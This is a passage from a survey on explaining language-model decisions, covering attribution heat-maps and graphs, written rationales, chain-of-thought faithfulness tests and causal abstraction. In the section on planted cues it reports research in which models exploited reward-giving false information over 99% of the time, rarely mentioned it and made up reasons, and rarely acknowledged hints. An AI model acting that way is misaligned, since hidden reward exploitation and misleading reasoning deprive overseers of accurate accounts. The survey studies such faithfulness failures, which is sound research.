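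For each remaining case, they explained the difference between the two logits with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. This is a contrastive explanation like Yin and Neubig's, with the better token as the foil. The heat map colours input tokens red if they favour the wrong token and blue if they favour the better one.

They also drew an attribution graph whose nodes are hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model holds for one token position at one layer. Its edges show how contributions pass from layer to layer. Unlike Anthropic's features, these nodes have a location but no meaning. The graph might show that the position of "Dallas" became important at a certain layer, but not that the hidden state there represents "Texas".

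### What the heat-maps revealed

Two annotators sorted the cases by whether the cause was visible in the heat-map, only in the graph, or in neither. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat-map was enough in most cases. On MATH, a large share of the failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

An appendix counts 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. The heat-map revealed the cause in 34 of them, or 60%, and gave no clue in the other 23. These proportions may not hold more widely, because the shares in the table above imply about 145 suitable cases for those three benchmarks. The samples that Tan and colleagues used to check agreement between the annotators give a rough idea of how often both displays failed:

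| Sample | Cases | Explained by heat-map or graph | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| EvalPlus, first sample | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| EvalPlus, second sample | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| MATH | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The annotators did not align their definitions until just before the second EvalPlus sample. They had agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the first EvalPlus sample, and they then agreed on 88% of the second. The results from the earlier samples are therefore better evidence of the difference between MATH and the other benchmarks than of the exact shares. They also suggest that the graph explained few failures that the heat-map didn't, since the number of cases explained by neither is close to the 23 in which the heat-map gave no clue.

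One failure that the heat-map did reveal involved a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where "and" would have followed the instruction. The heat-map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, though it had in the larger Qwen3-4B. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

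But a reader can see this fault only if they already know that "commas" should have mattered. The heat-map also doesn't show why the smaller model didn't use the word. The model may have failed to connect it with the punctuation mark, or may have made the connection and lost it in a later layer.

In another failed task, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt. The heat-map showed strong support for both options, so it did not explain why "First" scored 5.25 logits higher. In the graph, support for the brackets jumped at layer 16 and briefly exceeded support for "First", but "First" gained more in later layers. This shows where in the network the mistake arose, but not what the later layers were computing.

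### Why mathematics was different

In one MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B calculated 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote "0" after "1.4", where the correct digit was "1" (the answer is about 1.415). Tan and colleagues note that their graph adds up all the numbers in each hidden state, while an arithmetic error may depend on individual neurons. Tracing the calculation might therefore require a finer graph. This is still a conjecture, because they left that analysis to future work.

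The example also shows why a better heat-map might not help. The relevant inputs are obviously 1.0175 and 20, and a correct calculation would depend on them too. The mistake lies in what the model did with them. In the graph for another MATH case, the marker at the start of the text contributed most to the wrong answer, and the written reasoning contributed little. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a bias inside the model. But such markers often receive large scores regardless of the text, which is why the heat-maps leave them out.

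In a separate test, the researchers took 60 random failures from all four benchmarks and masked the tokens with the highest AttnLRP scores one at a time. The model stopped preferring the wrong token in every case, after 1.7 masked tokens on average. Masking by simple gradient scores took 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. The 60 cases probably included some that the annotators couldn't explain, so highlighting can identify tokens that control a mistake without showing why the model made it.

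### How far the results reach

The analysis covers only mistakes that replacing one token would have fixed. About four-fifths of the failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus did not qualify. On IFEval and GAIA2, this was usually because the researchers found no alternative token that led to a correct response. The heat-map could therefore have explained at most about a fifth of the failures collected on IFEval. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover mistakes that build up over several steps.

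Tan and colleagues also used heat-maps to follow improvement. When they ran the IFEval failures through models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, most of the wrong preferences disappeared, and the words of the instruction began to count against the wrong token. The same happened gradually during the training of a different 7-billion-parameter model. They take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores divide up the preference for the wrong token, so some of them tend to turn negative when that preference reverses. The negative scores on the instruction are more informative than the presence of negative scores somewhere in the prompt.

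### Is an internal account worth the trouble?

Internal explanations are incomplete too. Anthropic's graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, they contain error terms, and they gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Graphs of hidden states take less computation, but they summarise each state as one number, which loses information in much the same way as token scores do. A complete account would list every operation in the network, which would be too much for anyone to read.

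These graphs are hard to read. Tan and colleagues looked for recurring types among the graphs of the 23 failures that the heat-maps had not explained, but found no clean groups. The largest changes did tend to occur in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers. They also note that methods based on learned features require a separate substitute for each model, usually work only on short prompts, and take considerable expertise.

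Researchers can make internal accounts more readable by looking for representations that the model can put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in work from July 2026. If a model could report "Texas" as its intermediate step, a researcher wouldn't have to work out what a feature means. The report would still need a test like the California swap, because a model could name Texas without having used it to reach "Austin".

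Like highlighting, the Dallas graph omits a great deal, but it includes an intermediate step that no highlight of the prompt can contain. The experiment confirmed that changing this step changes the answer. A partial explanation can be enough if it covers the part someone is asking about.

The better defence of highlights is that many people are not asking about the model's internal steps. Someone checking a summary wants to know which paragraph a claim came from, and someone whose prompt produces a bad answer wants to know which words to change. In Tan and colleagues' test, masking one or two tokens was enough to remove the mistakes. A feature graph would take hours of work and add little for these purposes.

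This defence holds only for questions about the input text. A user can find out whether the model noticed the word "Dallas" by replacing it with "Oakland". But a developer who has corrected the model's stored fact about the capital of Texas may want to know which other answers will change. That depends on which answers use the stored fact, and highlighting "Dallas" and "capital" doesn't show this.

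## Explanations written in words

A written rationale explains a decision in free text, so it can use words that never appear in the input. For the Dallas prompt, it can include "Texas", which no highlight can mark. It can also describe relations between words, missing information and facts about the world. Language models write such explanations easily, but checking whether an explanation matches what led to the answer is much harder.

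### What a sentence can express

A written rationale can explain more than a highlight for the neutral pair about the guitarist on a stage. In the hypothesis "The man is a professional musician", a highlight can mark "professional". A rationale can read, "The premise doesn't mention the man's job, and amateurs play on stages too." This rationale identifies the missing information, relates "stage" to "professional" and adds a fact that neither sentence contains.

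Wiegreffe and Marasović describe free text as more expressive than highlights, and generally more readable, because it isn't limited to the words of the input. In one of their examples, a racing dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. A highlight could mark "track" and "yard", but the contradiction depends on the fact that people rarely have a racetrack in their yard.

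Text can also distinguish the AND model from the OR model, which had identical Shapley values. "Both words were necessary" describes the AND model, and "either word was enough" describes the OR model. In principle, a long enough text could describe any behaviour.

The same freedom allows a model to write a false explanation. A deletion score comes from running the model and measuring its output, so even a poor score reflects something the model did. A written rationale is further output that may not describe how the model made its decision. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat "asleep" as a sign of contradiction, and then learns to imitate human justifications. It may write "Nobody can play a guitar while asleep", which is true but has nothing to do with how it chose the label.

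The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. That may be too sweeping, since everything a model writes depends on its internal states. But a model can learn to write convincing justifications without learning to describe those states accurately.

### Before or after the answer

Sun distinguishes three ways of producing an answer and a rationale:

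- **Answer first:** the model chooses an answer from the input, then writes a rationale from the input and the answer.
- **Rationale first:** the model writes a rationale from the input, then chooses an answer from the input and the rationale. A chain of thought works this way.
- **Joint:** a single model learns to produce both.

A rationale can influence a model's answer only if the model writes it first. Even then, the model still has the whole input when it answers. It could write three sentences about how guitarists earn a living and then answer "neutral" because of the word "professional" in the input. Joint models have the same problem because they write the answer and the rationale one token at a time, so one has to come before the other. The joint models trained in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) produced the label as their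 first token, so the rationale could not have influenced it.

Asking a model for a rationale can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that explaining an answer affects a model's accuracy, so a user may get reasons for an answer that the model would not have given if it hadn't been asked to explain.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

The tests for highlights don't transfer directly, because nobody can delete a rationale's words from an input that never contained them. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, therefore proposed a test that changes the input and then examines the new rationale:

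1. A second model proposes words to insert, with four candidates at each of four random positions.
2. The researchers keep the insertions that change the predicted label.
3. They check whether the rationale for the new label contains at least one inserted word. If it doesn't, they count it as unfaithful.

In one case, the premise described a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and gave the rationale "Not all men are tall". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the label changed to "contradiction", but the new rationale, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

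The researchers tested four versions of T5, a language model. The versions differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and rationale, and in whether the rationale depended on the answer. None was consistently more faithful than the others. When the researchers added random adjectives and adverbs to the proposed insertions, the highest failure rates were 37% on e-SNLI, 59% on CoS-E and 52% on ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The e-SNLI rate is 37% because an insertion changed the label for 67% of the pairs, and the rationale left out the inserted word in 55% of those cases.

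These rates are not estimates of how often rationales are unfaithful in general. Trying more insertions would probably find more failures. An insertion can also work indirectly, for example if "blue" makes the model pay more attention to "tall". Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare but did not test this.

The test is also easy to pass. "A blue suit is not a tall person" would pass because it contains "blue", and so would a rationale that repeated the entire input. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for the trade-off between short rationales and ones that cover more of the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) examines concepts instead of single words, comparing those that most affect a model's answers with those that appear in its explanations.

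Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in a rationale lead to the same answer on their own. Many e-SNLI rationales follow templates, so the researchers could turn them back into sentence pairs. One model labelled a pair "neutral" because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When the researchers turned this rationale into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment".

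According to the paper's results table, 7.7% to 9.7% of e-SNLI rationales failed this test. An input could be rebuilt from only 39% to 45% of the pairs, and about 17% to 24% of those pairs failed.

### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied a similar idea to chains of thought. They added a cue that favoured one answer, such as a remark suggesting option A or a series of worked examples whose answers were all A. They counted a chain of thought as unfaithful if the cue changed the model's answer but the chain of thought didn't mention the cue.

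*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with the question of whether 3! (three factorial) equals 3 or 6. Without a suggested answer, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and answers 6. After a suggestion that the answer is 3, it writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3.

Later tests covered reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic gave hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, which acknowledged them in its chain of thought only 25% of the time on average, according to *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post that summarises the research. In another experiment, models could earn rewards by exploiting incorrect information. They did so more than 99% of the time but mentioned it less than 2% of the time, and instead made up reasons for the wrong answer.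 These findings, from a developer's own research, suggest that written reasoning is not a complete record of the computation.

### Omission or false account?

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model's explanation leaves out a cue that influenced its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the model may not recognise the cue as a cue, in which case there is no reason to expect the model to mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2026, according to Sun, that the omission may mean only that the chain of thought is incomplete, because the model could write only a limited amount.

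Some omissions can reasonably be defended as incompleteness, since every explanation leaves something out. A text can omit a cue even if every step it contains contributed to the answer. But incompleteness can't explain a step like "3! = 3", which is false and seems to be there only to reach the suggested answer. It also can't explain made-up reasons for exploiting a reward. Even when the defence holds, someone who reads the text to find out whether a hint influenced the answer will reach the wrong conclusion if the text omits the hint.

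Letting the model write more would help to separate the two explanations. If it then mentions the cue, the shorter text was probably just incomplete. The results also depend on what counts as mentioning a cue, which is why *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves cue tests out of its comparison of faithfulness measures.

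### Changing the reasoning itself

Other tests leave the question alone and change the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues introduced four of them in 2023:

- cut the text short and ask for the answer immediately;
- add a mistake to one step and let the model continue from there;
- replace the text with meaningless symbols such as dots;
- reword the beginning and let the model continue.

If the model relies on its written reasoning, the first three changes should affect the answer and the rewording should not. But a model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning will fail the first three tests even if its reasoning is sound. Parcalabescu and Frank note that in Lanham and colleagues' results, written reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

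In 2025, Tutek and colleagues developed a test that changes the model instead of the text. They train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step of its written reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin", they could make it forget that Dallas is in Texas. If it still answers "Austin", it may have reached the answer another way. But training a model to forget one fact can disturb others. Sun cites a 2026 study in which forgetting irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially.

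### Is this faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests that edit the input or the chain of thought measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could use separate internal pathways for its answers and its explanations, and the two could agree even if the explanation didn't describe how the model reached the answer.

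They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models, which no one had done before. For four of those models, the table shows the percentage of 100 e-SNLI examples where the explanation counted as faithful under each test. The first test applies to rationales written after the answer, and the others to chains of thought.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
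| Inserted word | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Planted cue | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Text cut short | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistake added | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Text replaced by symbols | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Text reworded | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

GPT-2 scores either 0% or 100% on every test of chains of thought because its answers hardly change in response to the edits. It counts as faithful on tests where the answer should stay the same and unfaithful on tests where it should change. The tests may be detecting different parts of faithfulness, so their disagreement doesn't prove that none of them detects it, but a single score can't settle whether a model's rationales are faithful.

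The objection casts more doubt on what passing a test shows than on what failing one shows. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, but not sufficient. A rationale that leaves out a word that reversed the answer has left out something that mattered, whatever happened inside the model.

Even a failure can be accidental, though, because an answer that changes after an insertion might have changed anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, and that removing a comma can change the output. Running the original input several times would show how often the answer changes without an insertion.

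Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, looks at how the input contributes to each output. It computes Shapley values for the input tokens twice, once for the answer and once for the rationale, and compares the two lists. Each list is first divided by the sum of its absolute values. In the sleeping guitarist example, the answer's Shapley values were 0.20 for "plays" and 0.60 for "asleep", which become 0.25 and 0.75. If the rationale had shares of 0.75 and 0.25 (invented numbers), the cosine similarity would be

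(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.6

where 1 means that both outputs use the tokens in the same proportions. Admoni, Amir and colleagues, in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made such comparisons on a larger scale and report that the features behind an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasises.

CC-SHAP relies on one score per token, so it can't tell AND from OR. It also doesn't account for what the rationale means. The rationale "A man can easily play a guitar while asleep" might depend on "plays" and "asleep" in the same proportions as the opposite statement. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's internal workings than tests that compare outputs, not that it measures faithfulness.

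### Is the rationale enough to determine the answer?

Most of these tests look for one particular kind of failure. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, developed a more general test of whether a rationale contains enough information to account for the model's output. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and writes an explanation.
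2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each new input.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the original one.

Suppose the explanation for the neutral pair is "Playing on a stage does not make someone a professional". The model might invent another neutral pair, with a violinist on a stage as the premise and "She is a professional" as the hypothesis. If the explanation is only "The man is a musician", the invented pairs could have any of the three labels, so the explanation is insufficient.

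Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs are possible. Nguyen and colleagues proved that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another if the model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same. "The man is asleep" would be sufficient if every premise described someone playing an instrument, but not if some premises described people in bed. Letting the model choose the inputs is meant to favour its explanations, because it tests them against the model's own interpretation of what they imply.

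Nguyen and colleagues found the explanations generally insufficient, whether the model wrote them before or after its answer. Sufficiency was only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy. The method agreed with more specialised tests where both applied. However, it compares the model's outputs with each other, so a sufficient explanation need not describe the computation behind the answer. A low score might also mean that the model is bad at inventing inputs. A rationale that just repeats the label could score well unless the researchers removed the label first.

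The finding about size seems to conflict with *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which reports that faithfulness rises with model size within each model family. Both can be true, because a larger model might mention more of the words that affect its answer and still leave out too much for the explanation to determine that answer. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no clear trend with size among their models.

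### Training for one measure and testing on others

If the measures captured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either on the highest-scoring chain alone or on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring chains.

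Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved scores on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the forgetting test improved scores on the other measures in 47 of 55. Training on one of the four tests improved scores on the others less often, in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If training had no effect on the other measures, half of the cases would still improve by chance, so 45 of 72 is not impressive.

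Two of the tests may conflict. When the researchers trained models to respond to added mistakes, the models became worse at ignoring harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in the text can also start reacting to ones that don't matter.

The gains were also small. Training on the contrast between good and bad texts raised the scores by an average of 0.020, and training on good texts alone raised them by 0.013, mostly on scales from −1 to 1. Combining two trained models had a bigger effect. In one case it raised the score for texts cut short from 0.12 to 0.38, but the rewording score moved further from its ideal value of zero.

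Some of the improvement was visible in the text. One question was about a good strategy for improving health, and the correct answer was a spa trip. Before training, the model chose this answer but generated an explanation that spa trips do little for health. After training, its explanation was that rest is good for health. The new explanation fits the answer better, but this doesn't show that the model used that fact to choose it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the measures with one another without establishing that any of them is valid.

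### Guiding the text with highlights

Two methods try to combine the strengths of both forms by using highlights to guide what the model writes.

Yuan and colleagues call their method G-TEx. It has four steps:

1. They train a model to predict labels only.
2. They extract highlights from its attention weights, as single tokens, token pairs or pairs of spans.
3. They draw a graph with the input tokens as nodes and edges between the highlighted tokens.
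4. They add a layer to the language model that mixes each token's representation with those of its neighbours in the graph. They then train this model to write a label followed by a rationale.

In the sleeping guitarist example, an edge between "plays" and "asleep" would pass information between the two words before the model starts to write, which should make the model more likely to mention both.

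The main test inserted random adjectives into the inputs, following Atanasova and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of all inputs for which an insertion changed the label and the rationale didn't mention the inserted adjective.

| Guidance | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.68 | 22.52 | 68.96 | 70.50 |
| Important tokens listed in the input | 14.71 | 24.45 | 68.90 | 68.82 |
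| Graph of single tokens | 11.07 | 14.75 | 57.48 | 58.32 |
| Graph of token pairs | 11.00 | 15.68 | 76.94 | 68.08 |
| Graph of span pairs | 10.08 | 14.64 | 76.39 | 63.76 |

All three graphs helped on e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. On ComVE, T5 did worse with graphs of pairs than with no guidance. Yuan and colleagues explain that the first part of every ComVE input is the same question, so links between the two parts carry little information.

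The largest improvement over the unguided models was 12.18 percentage points, for BART on ComVE, but most of it came from insertions changing the label less often. The percentages for inputs whose label changed imply that insertions changed the label for about 77% of inputs without guidance and 66% with it. When the label did change, guidance only slightly reduced how often the rationale omitted the inserted word, from 91.09% to 87.91%. The e-SNLI results are more convincing, since the same omission rate for T5 fell from 47.70% to 33.25% with span pairs.

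Human raters found that G-TEx could make rationales less redundant and better overall. The rationales also resembled human-written ones slightly more, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

The other method, CLUE, explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes how CLUE finds pairs of text spans that agree or conflict. A pair can link the claim to the evidence or one piece of evidence to another. CLUE then steers the model to write about these relations. For example, if one source dates a bridge to 1932 and another to 1935, the explanation should attribute the uncertainty to the conflicting dates. CLUE needs access to the model's internals but, according to Sun, no further training.

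To measure faithfulness, the researchers extended the word-insertion test from changes in the answer to changes in uncertainty, such as a shift from 90% confidence to 50%. Across three models and two datasets, CLUE's explanations tracked uncertainty more faithfully than explanations from prompts that didn't identify the spans. Human raters also judged CLUE's explanations more helpful, more informative, less redundant and more logically consistent with the input.

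### What the highlights leave unchecked

Both methods give the model better information for writing an explanation, but CLUE provides more than G-TEx because it includes whether two spans agree or conflict. An edge in G-TEx's graph connects "plays" with "asleep" without recording that they conflict. The model has to supply that relation from what it has learned about language and from the human rationales in its training data. It may write the relation that people would expect, even if something else produced the label.

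Errors in the highlights can also carry over into the text. If the attention weights are highest for the wrong words, G-TEx encourages the model to write a fluent sentence about those words. G-TEx also takes its highlights from a model trained only to predict labels, while the final label comes from a model with an extra layer and further training. The two models could reach the same label for different reasons, and the graph would then describe the first model's decision instead of the final model's.

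The word-insertion test checks only whether the rationale mentions certain words, so it doesn't check statements about missing information, such as the man's job in the neutral pair.

Readers may prefer to check the evidence for themselves. In a fact-checking study that Sun summarises, people validating an AI system's verdicts generally considered the source evidence the most reliable information they had. A rationale that points to two conflicting passages can help them even if it describes the model's reasoning badly, because they can read the passages and judge the conflict.

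## What a more expressive explanation method would have to provide

Highlights are easier to check than written rationales, but they can express less. Heyen and colleagues wanted both advantages, and in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* they called for explanations that are human-interpretable, objective, scalable and expressive. They did not define these terms exactly, but each can be made precise enough to test in an experiment.

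| Demand | Testable condition |
|---|---|
| Human-interpretable | People who see the explanation predict the model's output on new inputs better than people who don't |
| Objective | Two analysts get the same result, and changing the input or the model could prove it wrong |
| Scalable | Explaining a large model costs less than the explanation is worth to the user |
| Expressive | Models that behave differently in a way that matters to the user get different explanations |

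An explanation must be more than readable to help people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. Heyen and colleagues considered highlights easier to measure objectively because the scores are numbers, whereas free text usually needs human judges. They don't seem to have meant that the scores are accurate, and two analysts can compute identical scores that misdescribe the model.

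### Checking an explanation against the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, give an exact form to the idea of checking an explanation. They require "agreement" between the explanation and the model:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the change in the output after an intervention, such as removing a word. Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicts before anyone runs the altered input, and ξ is the largest acceptable error. Madsen and colleagues measure changes in logits, but probabilities are enough for the invented model of the sleeping guitarist. In the table, each word's score is the predicted fall in probability from removing that word, and the predicted fall from removing both words is the sum of their scores.

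| | Remove "plays" | Remove "asleep" | Remove both | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in probability | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| Deletion scores | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values and pair score | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Among methods that give each word one score, only LIME passes all three tests at a tolerance of 0.15. Deletion scores would look perfect if the only test were removing one word at a time, because they record exactly those results. Analysts therefore need to agree on the interventions before they compare explanations. Madsen and colleagues add that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise, a changed output may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar text.

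Another check is to repeat an explanation under slightly different conditions. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two tests by Ding and Koehn. One compares the importance scores of words for a model with those for a smaller model trained to imitate it, and the other compares scores before and after a controlled change to the input. It is reassuring if the scores stay stable, but a change doesn't prove that the method is wrong. The smaller model may give the same answers by relying on different words, and a faithful explanation should then change.

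### Requirements for a surrogate model

Leemann and colleagues set four requirements for a surrogate model before designing SLALOM, their method that gives each token two scores. People should be able to read the surrogate's parameters directly, transformers should be able to represent the surrogate easily, and fitting it should remain computationally practical for larger models. Finally, if a model already follows the surrogate's formula, the fitted parameters should match the model's own.

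Recovery is a strong form of objectivity because it allows only one correct result. To meet this requirement, Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of SLALOM's token importances. Without that rule, two analysts could report importances of −2 and 2 and of 0 and 4 for the same model, because adding the same constant to every token's importance leaves all the weights unchanged. When they trained a small DistilBERT model on data generated by a known SLALOM formula, the scores they recovered matched the true ones well. Real models follow the formula only roughly, so the guarantee of recovery does not extend to them.

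Jacovi and Goldberg's work on misleading highlights suggests that the interpretation readers would naturally give an explanation must also be true of the model.

### Where the demands conflict

Expressive explanations tend to be long. A list of the model's outputs for all 4,096 subsets of a 12-word text is too long to use. Twelve Shapley values are readable, but they can be the same whether the model requires both of two words or only one of them. The best compromise depends on the user. Someone who will delete only one word needs the 12 single-deletion results, while someone who wants to know whether either of two words would have been enough also needs the output with both deleted.

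Free-text explanations are hard to evaluate objectively because two judges can disagree about whether a sentence mentions a cause, and a numerical test may not settle the disagreement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) evaluates a measure of whether a model needs its chain of thought. The measure compares answer probabilities with and without attention to the written reasoning. Blocking that attention should change the probabilities more for a model that relies on its reasoning, but in a comparison of two models, they changed less for the more faithful one. The paper judges the measure unreliable on its own and relies mainly on gradients.

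Explanations based on internal features can be hard to reproduce. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 research on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's hidden states into features. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features, and random versions matched fully trained ones on some common tests. Anthropic's graphs use a related technique, so these results are a reason for caution about the graphs but don't measure their reliability.

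### Starting with the user's task

Deciding what the user needs before choosing a form of explanation can ease these conflicts. Sun distinguishes plausibility from utility, meaning how much an explanation helps people achieve a goal, and argues that no single form or measure is sufficient for every task. CLUE, for example, focuses on conflicting evidence to meet a need that fact-checkers had expressed.

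Some tasks don't need a very expressive explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring model that gives weight to "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". Highlighting that word is enough to raise a suspicion of bias. The paper also cites a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience when it needed people to enter patient data into a computer. A fairness measure based on gender or race would miss this rule, but highlighted words might reveal it. In drug discovery, an explanation can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because it only suggests a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

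Other tasks, such as predicting the side effects of correcting a stored fact, need an internal explanation and a way to test it.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a standard for testing whether a small program describes the steps inside a network. Researchers match each variable in the program with some part of the network's internal state. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program and changing the matching state in the network always lead to the same output. In practice, researchers usually change the network's state by replacing it with the state from a run on another input.

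Suppose someone proposes a program with two variables for sentence pairs about a man's job:

- S is 1 if the premise establishes that he is a professional musician, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if the hypothesis claims that he is one, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is "entailment" if both are 1, and "neutral" otherwise.

For the premise "A man plays a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "The man is a professional musician", S is 0 and C is 1. For the premise "A professional musician tunes his violin" and the hypothesis "The man is tall", S is 1 and C is 0. The program labels both pairs neutral.

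| Run | S | C | Output predicted by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitarist pair, unchanged | 0 | 1 | neutral |
| Violinist pair, unchanged | 1 | 0 | neutral |
| Guitarist pair with the violinist's S | 1 | 1 | entailment |
| Guitarist pair with the violinist's C | 0 | 0 | neutral |

Copying S is the most informative test, because the program predicts entailment even though both original pairs are neutral. If the network also answers "entailment", it has combined the two pieces of information as the program does. If it doesn't, either the program is wrong or the researchers matched S with the wrong part of the network.

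One successful swap is not enough, because the copied state might record only that the premise contains the word "professional". The premise "A man stands beside a professional musician" can test for this. The man's own job is unknown, so copying S from this premise should leave the label neutral. A network that merely matched the word would answer "entailment". The share of such swaps that the program predicts correctly measures how accurate it is. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California tested one intermediate variable in much the same way.

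Causal abstraction can only test a proposed program, so someone must first guess the right variables. The rule for finding S in the network must also be simple. A complicated enough rule could compute the man's job by itself, and passing the test would then reveal little about the network.

### Training models to be easier to explain

Explanations are easier to test if training has prepared the model for the test. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues argued that neither of the field's two main approaches had reliably produced faithful explanations. The intrinsic approach builds the explanation into the model's structure, but often only part of the model is interpretable. For example, attention weights are easy to read, but they apply to representations produced by a black box. The other approach explains the model post hoc, and later studies have repeatedly found such methods unfaithful.

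Madsen and colleagues therefore called for new approaches and described three that were emerging. Developers could train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it, train it so that researchers can easily measure faithfulness, or train it to explain itself. They warned that self-explanation could be dangerous, because models learn it from people who can't see how the model works. Their argument concerns faithfulness, not whether people understand the explanations.

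Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, had already tried the second of these approaches, measurable faithfulness, on the language model RoBERTa. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch complete and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. Because the model has been trained on masked text, a drop in accuracy after masking is better evidence that the hidden tokens mattered. Across 16 classification datasets, this training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, although it took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed on two synthetic datasets.

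To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps and recalculated the ranking each time. They compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after random masking. The score is the area between the two curves, in percent, and a negative score means the ranking was worse than random. These are the results for the smaller of two RoBERTa models:

| Highlighting method | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Synthetic questions (bAbI-2) |
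|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |

The search ranks first partly because it directly optimises the measure used for the ranking. Methods that keep the signs of the scores also have an advantage, because they can push the model towards the wrong answer by masking only the tokens that support the right one. The study used models trained to fill in masked words, not models that generate text from left to right, which it left for future work.

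### Explanations made of concepts

A concept-level explanation scores ideas such as "sleep" or "music" instead of words. One post-hoc way to find concepts is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's hidden states. But the model may not use the information a probe finds. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which probes for linguistic properties did as well on untrained models as on trained ones.

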